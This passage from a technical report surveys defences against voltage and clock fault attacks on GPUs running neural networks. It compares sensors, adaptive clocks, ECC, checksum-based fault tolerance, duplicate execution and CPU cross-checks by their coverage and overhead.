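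This is encouraging, but the sensor protects only Intel's management engine, a small processor separate from the main CPU cores. When it detects a glitch, it resets that engine and leaves the rest of the chip running. Protecting a GPU is harder. Its ordinary workloads already cause large voltage droops, so a sensitive sensor might keep interrupting legitimate work. A droop or an electromagnetic pulse can also be confined to one part of the chip, so a GPU would need sensors in many places.

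Tuncer (2021), in *Voltage-Variation Detection Under Clock Fluctuations*, notes that small irregularities in a clock also make voltage attacks hard to detect, because both affect whether a signal seems late. Similarly, Intel's sensor does not react if the voltage and clock speed rise together. This is probably a minor problem for timing faults, since the higher voltage also speeds up the protected circuits.

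Power use should not be an obstacle to adding detectors to a GPU. A thousand of the research detectors described in *A 54-μW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection* would use about 0.05 watts, while a large GPU uses hundreds of watts.

A determined attacker may still find a glitch that a sensor misses. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, Askeland, Nikova and Nikov tested three published sensor designs on an FPGA and caused faults that each failed to report. Buhren and colleagues consider detectors promising but also expect that some glitch shapes could escape a given one.

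They cite an Nvidia patent in which circuits with separate power supplies monitor one another. A later Nvidia patent by Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describes two detectors that can each trigger a reset. Only one depends on a shared set of reference voltages, so a fault in those references should not disable both. Neither patent shows that Nvidia uses the design it describes in its GPUs.

### Clocks that slow down when the voltage drops

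A chip can also respond to low voltage by slowing its clock, which gives late signals time to arrive. In the earlier example at 0.75 V, the slow path needs 552 picoseconds. Slowing the clock by 9%, from 1,980 to about 1,810 MHz, would be enough to make the result correct again.

Engineers designed such adaptive clocks for ordinary droops, but they should also help against undervolting through the driver. A regulator typically takes microseconds to change its output, and the clock completes nearly 2,000 cycles per microsecond. A one-millisecond disturbance like those in *Lightning* would last about two million cycles. Even an adaptive clock that responded fairly slowly would protect nearly all of them, so the victim's program would run more slowly instead of returning wrong numbers.

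An adaptive clock is much less useful against a sharp physical glitch. If an electromagnetic pulse delays a signal within a single cycle, the fault occurs before the clock can react. A detector that measures only voltage would also miss an attacker who raises the clock speed without changing the voltage.

The clock might also correct for an attack without reporting it, leaving the attack unnoticed. A better design would record each unusual voltage drop. *Power Supply Glitch Detection* (2022), a patent application, describes a detector that reacts only to voltage changes above set limits of size and duration. Its signal can change how other circuits operate, and could also alert the customer.

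Makers may be tempted to use the extra safety to reduce the guardband and save energy. That would leave the chip less margin for glitches that are too fast for the clock to handle.

### Checking who sends the request

Besides locked pairs, Qiu and colleagues propose checking the identity of anyone who tries to change the GPU's settings. Their first version would build on Graviton, a research design for protected GPU computing. Before using the driver, guests and the hypervisor would both have to prove their identity with the help of a protected area that belongs to the guest. But the researchers note that earlier voltage attacks had broken such areas on CPUs.

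Their second version therefore stores an identifier below the hypervisor, where only the platform's management engine can read it. Each request to change the device goes through this engine. It checks the identifier with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output identifies the chip because it depends on tiny manufacturing differences. The engine grants requests from the verified guest and refuses those from the hypervisor.

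This would stop a malicious host from changing the voltage if the management engine is secure. It would also prevent an honest host from lowering the GPU's power use when the building is short of electricity or cooling. Qiu and colleagues present the design as a diagram and have not built it, so there are no measurements of its speed or cost.

The management engine is a questionable safeguard when the threat includes physical faults. Intel added its timing sensor to protect this kind of processor, and Buhren and colleagues glitched the security processor that plays a similar role in AMD's chips. An attacker who controls the regulator can also bypass the engine, since they don't need to send it a request.

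An identity check would not stop a verified guest from choosing a voltage too low for the clock, whether by mistake or because an attacker has broken into the guest. Locked voltage and clock pairs would prevent this regardless of who sent the request, and the host could still choose among the safe settings. Locked pairs are therefore the better first step. With them in place, an identity check would mainly limit who can slow the GPU down.

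## Detecting wrong results while the GPU runs

If an attacker gets past the limits on voltage and clock, a system can still detect a wrong result before anyone uses it. Many workstation and datacentre GPUs already have one such check, error-correcting memory, but it detects only some of the errors.

### What ECC covers

ECC detects changes to a number after the GPU has stored it. When the GPU writes data to memory, it calculates a short code from the data and stores both. When it reads the data back, it checks that the two still match. Suppose a low voltage makes the GPU calculate 6 × 7 as 40. The GPU then stores 40 with a code that is valid for 40, so every later check passes and ECC misses the error. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) gives this limitation as the reason to check calculations while they run.

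ECC can fail for stored data too. *GPUThor*, which describes a Rowhammer attack on Nvidia workstation cards, infers that these cards store one byte of ECC code for every 16 bytes of data. Such a code corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three flips can look the same as a single flip of a different bit. On an A6000 with ECC turned on, the attack caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent error. In the silent error, three bits had flipped, but the card treated them as a single flip, changed a fourth bit that had been correct, and kept running.

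Detecting an error did not always prevent harm. The A6000 kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after it detected a double flip, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted data during that time. The researchers used both kinds of error to take over the host computer, although the double flips worked only if the host had a common memory protection turned off.

ECC still makes the attack much harder. Preparing it took about four days on the A6000 with ECC on, whereas the whole attack took about a minute with ECC off. The attack caused no bit flips on the HBM cards the researchers tested (HBM is the stacked memory in most large datacentre GPUs). An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the card's count of them largely stops increasing after a few thousand.

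ECC may miss some voltage and clock faults for other reasons. The inverted bytes on the overclocked card in Tel Aviv had eight wrong bits each, more than this kind of code can reliably detect. If a read returns an old block of data with its own code, the two will match, so ECC won't detect the error.

### Checking a multiplication with sums

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks the calculation itself. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced it in 1984 for operations on matrices, which are tables of numbers. Take two small matrices, with each inner pair of brackets holding one row:

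A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The columns of the product add up to 62 and 72, and the rows to 41 and 93. The GPU can also work out these totals without using the product. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying those two numbers by B gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those gives

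1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 54. The second column then adds up to 76 instead of 72, and the second row to 97 instead of 93. Both sums are 4 too high, so the error must be where that column and row cross, and subtracting 4 from that entry corrects it.

The check adds relatively little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while each set of expected totals takes about 17 million. The full overhead also includes reading the matrices again and adding up the entries of the product.

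Row totals alone can locate an error if the program keeps a second, weighted total. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that multiplies the first number in each row by 1, the second by 2 and so on before adding them. In the faulty row, the plain total is off by 4 and the weighted total by 8. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, the position of the error.

This works only if the row has one error. Two errors of +4 and −4 in the same row leave its plain total unchanged, though the column totals or the weighted total would still reveal them. A fault that corrupts much of the output will almost certainly change some total, but the program then has to recalculate the output instead of repairing single numbers.

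ABFT also cannot detect a wrong input if the GPU uses that same input to calculate the expected totals. If the GPU reads the 4 in A as 5, the product becomes [[19, 22], [50, 58]], with column totals of 69 and 80. If it uses the same wrong 5 when it adds up A, the expected totals are also 69 and 80, and the check passes. This matters for faults on the path between memory and the cores. For a network's weights, the sums can be calculated in advance from a clean copy. In this example, the stored sums 4 and 6 would still give expected totals of 62 and 72, so the check would fail. A layer's inputs change every time, so their sums cannot be calculated in advance.

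### Why small errors escape

The two sets of totals match exactly for whole numbers unless there is an error, but for floating-point numbers they usually differ slightly even without one, because the two calculations round at different points.

Between 128 and 256, BF16 can store only whole numbers. Suppose four outputs in a row should each be 150.4. The GPU stores each as 150, so they add up to 600, while a checksum calculated with more digits is 601.6. The check therefore needs a tolerance of at least 1.6 to avoid a false alarm when there is no fault. If a fault then flips the last bit of one output, 150 becomes 151 and the total becomes 601, which is closer to the checksum than the fault-free total was.

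The usual way to set the tolerance is to multiply the number of terms in each sum by the format's rounding error. This formula is valid only if the product is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, Khosla gives products of about 0.0005 for the 32-bit format and 32 for BF16, so the formula is not valid for BF16.

Khosla therefore measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free BF16 multiplications on an Nvidia Tesla T4, and set the tolerance to give an estimated one false alarm per million multiplications. The next step was to flip one bit in finished results, 200 times for each group of bits:

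| Flipped bit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign bit | 78% |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 5% |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0% |

The check caught 76% of exponent flips, below the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data. It missed all flips of the lowest mantissa bits, whether one, two or four bits were flipped.

The check missed some flips in the upper exponent bits, probably because flips that move a number towards zero cause only a limited error. By a rough calculation from Khosla's settings, a typical output had a magnitude of about 21, and the check could detect an error only if it changed a row total by more than about 13. The check would therefore miss nearly half of the faults that set a single output to zero. Half of the wrong values in the simulation by Tung and colleagues were zeros, but such faults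 often affect many values at once, which makes them easier to catch.

Gao and colleagues calculate a new tolerance for each matrix multiplication from the largest, smallest and average values in the matrices. In BF16, their check caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits but at most 20% of flips in the lowest. It gave no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. The check became less sensitive as the matrices grew, and for some data the share of flips it caught in the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 73% to zero.

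GPUs usually add up BF16 products in 32-bit precision and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking before this rounding can catch errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking after it, but this requires rewriting the multiplication kernel.

A programming mistake can also let very large errors go undetected. An error that produces infinity can turn the difference between the totals into NaN. A program that only checks whether the difference is greater than the tolerance will then accept the result, because any such comparison with NaN is false. Khosla found that the study's own code had mishandled infinite and NaN differences in this way, which had lowered some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points. The program must raise an alarm for any infinite or NaN difference.

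ABFT did poorly on machines with real defects. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tried it on 15 servers known to produce silent errors, and it raised frequent alarms on only one. They suggest that most errors were too small to exceed the tolerance or happened outside the matrix multiplications. The check may also have made errors rarer by keeping the chips less busy.

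These servers had already passed the manufacturer's tests, so their faults were probably subtle. An attacker who needs to change a network's answers has to cause larger errors. The errors most likely to go undetected are like those Omidi and colleagues saw on the undervolted RTX 3090, which hardly affected the network's accuracy.

### Checksums on chips at low voltage

In *Shavette*, Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues (2024) tested ABFT against real low-voltage errors on a GPU. They wanted to save energy by removing the guardband, using ABFT to detect when they had lowered the voltage too far. They ran the image classifier VGG-16 on an AMD RX 5600 XT and lowered the voltage in steps.

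ABFT works only for linear operations, such as matrix multiplications and convolutions. The researchers therefore ran the other operations, such as pooling, twice, using different code each time. The GPU sent its checksums, duplicate results and prediction to the CPU. If any checksums or duplicate results did not match, the CPU rejected the prediction, changed the voltage or clock, and repeated the calculation.

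At 1,780 MHz, the card's default voltage was 960 mV and the first errors appeared at 835 mV. Across three clock speeds, the method saved 18–25% of the energy and added about 3.5% to the running time. For LeNet, the check added about 7%, because adding up totals takes a larger share of the running time in a much smaller network.

The most useful result for an operator worried about attacks is that the check began to find errors well before the card crashed and before the classifier lost any accuracy. An attacker can skip this early warning by going straight to a lower voltage, but the errors should then be larger or more numerous, and so easier to catch, unless the card crashes first.

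*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a version for language models. It multiplies INT8 inputs and produces exact 32-bit integer results, so any mismatch is a real error. It ignores most errors because recalculating every one would waste energy.

One error-detection circuit estimates how many errors a multiplication contains and how large they are. In parts of a language model that pass their results straight to a normalisation step, a few large errors can ruin the output. Other parts tolerate a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The circuit triggers a recalculation at normal voltage only when the errors fall in the harmful range for that part.

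In one test, the researchers lowered the voltage from 0.9 V to 0.72 V for one component of OPT-1.3B. The model's perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with *ReaLM*. ReaLM's circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use. ReaLM used as much as 35.83% less energy than earlier protection methods, but only about 3% less for the most sensitive parts of the model.

These results all come from simulations of a custom accelerator, so they do not show how much overhead the method would add on a GPU. The researchers also set the limits by average performance on test data. That is reasonable for saving energy, but an attacker may target a single answer, and an error can change one important word without noticeably affecting the average.

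### Running the calculation twice

Running everything twice and comparing the results works for neural networks as well as for AES. If both runs round the same way, the comparison needs no tolerance and can catch even a wrong final digit. All 44 operations that Khosla repeated on the T4 gave identical results every time, but other cards or software may behave differently.

Detecting wrong results adds running time. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) compares several methods for a neural network accelerator. Duplicating the computation added 20–132% to the running time, and repeating individual instructions added 10–70%. The paper's own built-in checks added an average of 3.55% and caught over 98% of errors. Gao and colleagues report an overhead of more than 200% for duplicated execution, which is surprisingly high for doing the work twice.

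If two runs of the same computation give different results, something went wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which result is right. With three runs, the program can accept the result that at least two of them produce. This takes about three times as much computation as one run.

Ko and colleagues describe SwapCodes, a lower-overhead method that combines duplicated instructions with the error-correcting code (ECC) on the GPU's registers. ECC can then help detect errors in calculations as well as in stored data.

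### Looking for impossible values

Range checks look for numbers that a correct calculation would rarely or never produce. One such method, Ranger, produced the large drop in corrupted outputs described earlier for image classifiers and driving networks. It needs only one or two comparisons per value, but it misses wrong numbers that fall within the normal range.

Checking only for infinity and NaN takes even less computation, but it would have missed almost all the wrong values in the simulation by Tung and colleagues. During training, a program can check whether the loss has become NaN and, if so, skip that step. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) tested this with simulated permanent faults. In FP16, the check turned many crashes into temporary spikes in the loss, but some models still became much worse without any warning. In BF16, it reduced both problems. In the 8-bit format, it made little difference.

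Some systems look for unusual patterns instead of a single impossible number. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes one that uses a small trained classifier to monitor a language model as it generates text. If the model's behaviour looks abnormal, the system repeats part of the calculation. It prevented up to 95.33% of silent errors and increased the running time by an average of 4.12%.

*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines range checks with verification on the CPU. It is designed for drones, cars and satellites, where low voltage or radiation can flip bits in GPU memory. Before the network runs, it works out which values each layer can produce. If a layer can return only numbers between 0.1405 and 0.4926, for example, the sign bit and the top seven exponent bits are the same in every output, so a flip in any of them puts the number outside the range.

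*SAVE* ignores bits that change a value by less than 0.00001. It stores the numbers that are hardest to check in a small area of memory (6 MB in the tests) that it assumes to be reliable. The CPU compares the weights with its own copy and rechecks other vulnerable results while the GPU moves on to the next layer. If the CPU finds an error, the GPU restarts from the faulty layer.

In simulations, networks protected by *SAVE* kept their accuracy with about 4,000 flipped memory bits. *SAVE* increased running time by an average of 8% (10–15% for FP16 and INT8) and CPU work by 20%.

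*SAVE* is poorly suited to detecting voltage attacks on the GPU's core. Zheng and colleagues assume that registers and caches never fail, and they inject errors only into memory. When a multiplication reads its inputs from reliable memory, the CPU checks the weights but not the arithmetic. A late signal in a multiplier could therefore produce a wrong result that *SAVE* does not detect, unless the result is outside the expected range.

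### Watching how the program behaves

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) checks the GPU's performance counters rather than the computed numbers. These counters record events such as executed instructions and memory reads. *ShadowScope* records the counts during a trusted run, compares them kernel by kernel with those from a new run, and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

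The researchers tested it on two Nvidia cards against four attacks:

| Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting memory to run malicious code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down other programs' memory access | 100% | 4% |

False alarms were most common for very short kernels, because the counters gave too few readings. A proposed hardware version takes readings more often and slows programs by 4.6% on average.

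None of these tests involved voltage faults. A GPU that multiplies two numbers wrongly still executes the same instructions and reads the same memory, so the counts would probably look normal. *ShadowScope* might detect a fault that changes a loop or skips part of a kernel. It could also help against Rowhammer, where the unusual memory access is a sign of the attack.

### Coverage and cost

The coverage figures below come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

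| Check | Reported coverage | Reported cost | Main gap in a voltage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Corrects one flipped bit in 16 bytes, detects two | 6.25% of memory, up to 10% slower | Wrong calculations |
| ABFT in *Shavette* | Close to 100% of errors in single operations | About 3.5% more time | Errors below the tolerance |
| ABFT by Gao and colleagues | All flips in the top four BF16 exponent bits | About 12% more time on a Huawei accelerator | Moderate and small errors |
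| *ReaLM* | Rise in perplexity cut from 18.54 to 0.29 | 1.42% more area, 1.79% more power | Harmful errors that look tolerable |
| Running twice | Any difference between the runs | 20–132% more time | The same error in both runs |
| Range checks | Values outside the normal range | One or two comparisons per value | Wrong values within the range |
| NaN and infinity checks | About 1% of wrong values in one simulation | Very small | Nearly all other errors |
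| *SAVE* | Accuracy kept with about 4,000 memory flips | 8% more time, 20% more CPU work | Faults in arithmetic |
| *ShadowScope* | 95–100% of four other attacks | 4.6% more time for the hardware version | Wrong numbers from normal instructions |

For a neural network on a GPU, ABFT is the best starting point. It covers the operations that make up most of the network's computation, and *Shavette* tested it on real errors from a GPU running at low voltage. Range checks add little enough overhead to be used alongside it.

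### When someone causes the errors on purpose

Most of these methods come from research on accidental faults, which are rare. An attacker, however, can keep the voltage low for as long as they like and try again after each failure.

If the check runs on the same GPU, the low voltage affects it too. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) considers faults in both an accelerator's main computation and its checker. A fault in the checker alone can raise a false alarm, which wastes time but does no other harm. A more dangerous case is a fault in the result that the check misses because a matching fault in the checksum cancels it. Two random errors in a large calculation will seldom match exactly, but they only need to match to within the check's tolerance.

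The final comparison is more vulnerable because it depends on a single decision, like a signature check at start-up. *Shavette* avoids much of the risk by making the comparison on the CPU.

A low voltage that lasts through two runs of a calculation can cause the same error in both, because the same numbers go through the same slow circuit. The second run should therefore do the work differently, for example by processing the numbers in another order. Rinkinen and colleagues used different code for their duplicated operations for this reason. But changing the order can change the rounding, so the comparison again needs a tolerance.

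Slowing the clock for the second run would be a better safeguard, but only if the attacker cannot change the clock speed. In the *Lightning* threat model, the host controls the clock and could keep it at an unsafe speed for both runs.

The attacker must not be able to turn off the check or change its result. On an ordinary server, a malicious host could do both. Under confidential computing, the check can run inside the customer's protected virtual machine, where the host cannot alter it. *ShadowScope* would need more protection than this because Almusaddar and colleagues do not consider a malicious host. They assume that the attacker works only from within the GPU and cannot tamper with the counters.

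Even with a perfect check, an attacker can cause delays, because the system has to discard each wrong result and try again. A malicious host can stop a customer's program anyway, so causing delays gives it little new power. The software should still limit the number of retries and alert the customer, since repeated failures suggest an attack.

### Checking on another device

A CPU has its own voltage supply and clock, so disturbing the GPU does not affect it directly. An attacker who disturbed both would also have to make the errors on both match. The CPU can keep a clean copy of the weights and their sums, and comparing against this copy would expose errors the GPU made when reading the weights.

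Repeating all the GPU's work on the CPU would be far too slow. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a CPU took 2.2 seconds to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with ordinary floating-point code. Their shortened check with 8-bit integers took 38 milliseconds, which is still slow compared with a GPU.

Sending every result to the CPU is also slow. A BF16 matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is about 34 MB, which takes about 0.7 milliseconds to send over a 50 GB per second link. A GPU that performs 500 trillion operations per second can calculate the matrix in about 0.3 milliseconds. It is much faster for the GPU to add up each row and send only the 4,096 totals. The GPU could also make mistakes in those sums, but they would usually cause a mismatch rather than hide one.

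A second GPU could repeat the whole calculation quickly, though this requires twice the hardware. If the same host controls both cards, it can lower the voltage on both, but the error would escape detection only if both produced the same wrong result. Using a different model of GPU makes that less likely, since its slowest circuits are probably in different places. It may also round differently, so the comparison would need a tolerance.

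A customer who cannot afford to check everything can repeat a random sample on another device. Suppose they check one answer in 20 and an attacker corrupts 100 answers. The chance of checking at least one of the corrupted answers is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the attacker corrupts only one answer, the chance of catching it is 5%. The customer should choose the sample after the GPU has returned its answers, so that the attacker cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. Sampling works well against an attack that lowers a classifier's accuracy over many images. For a single decision that matters, such as whether a face matches a passport, the customer has to check that answer before acting on it.
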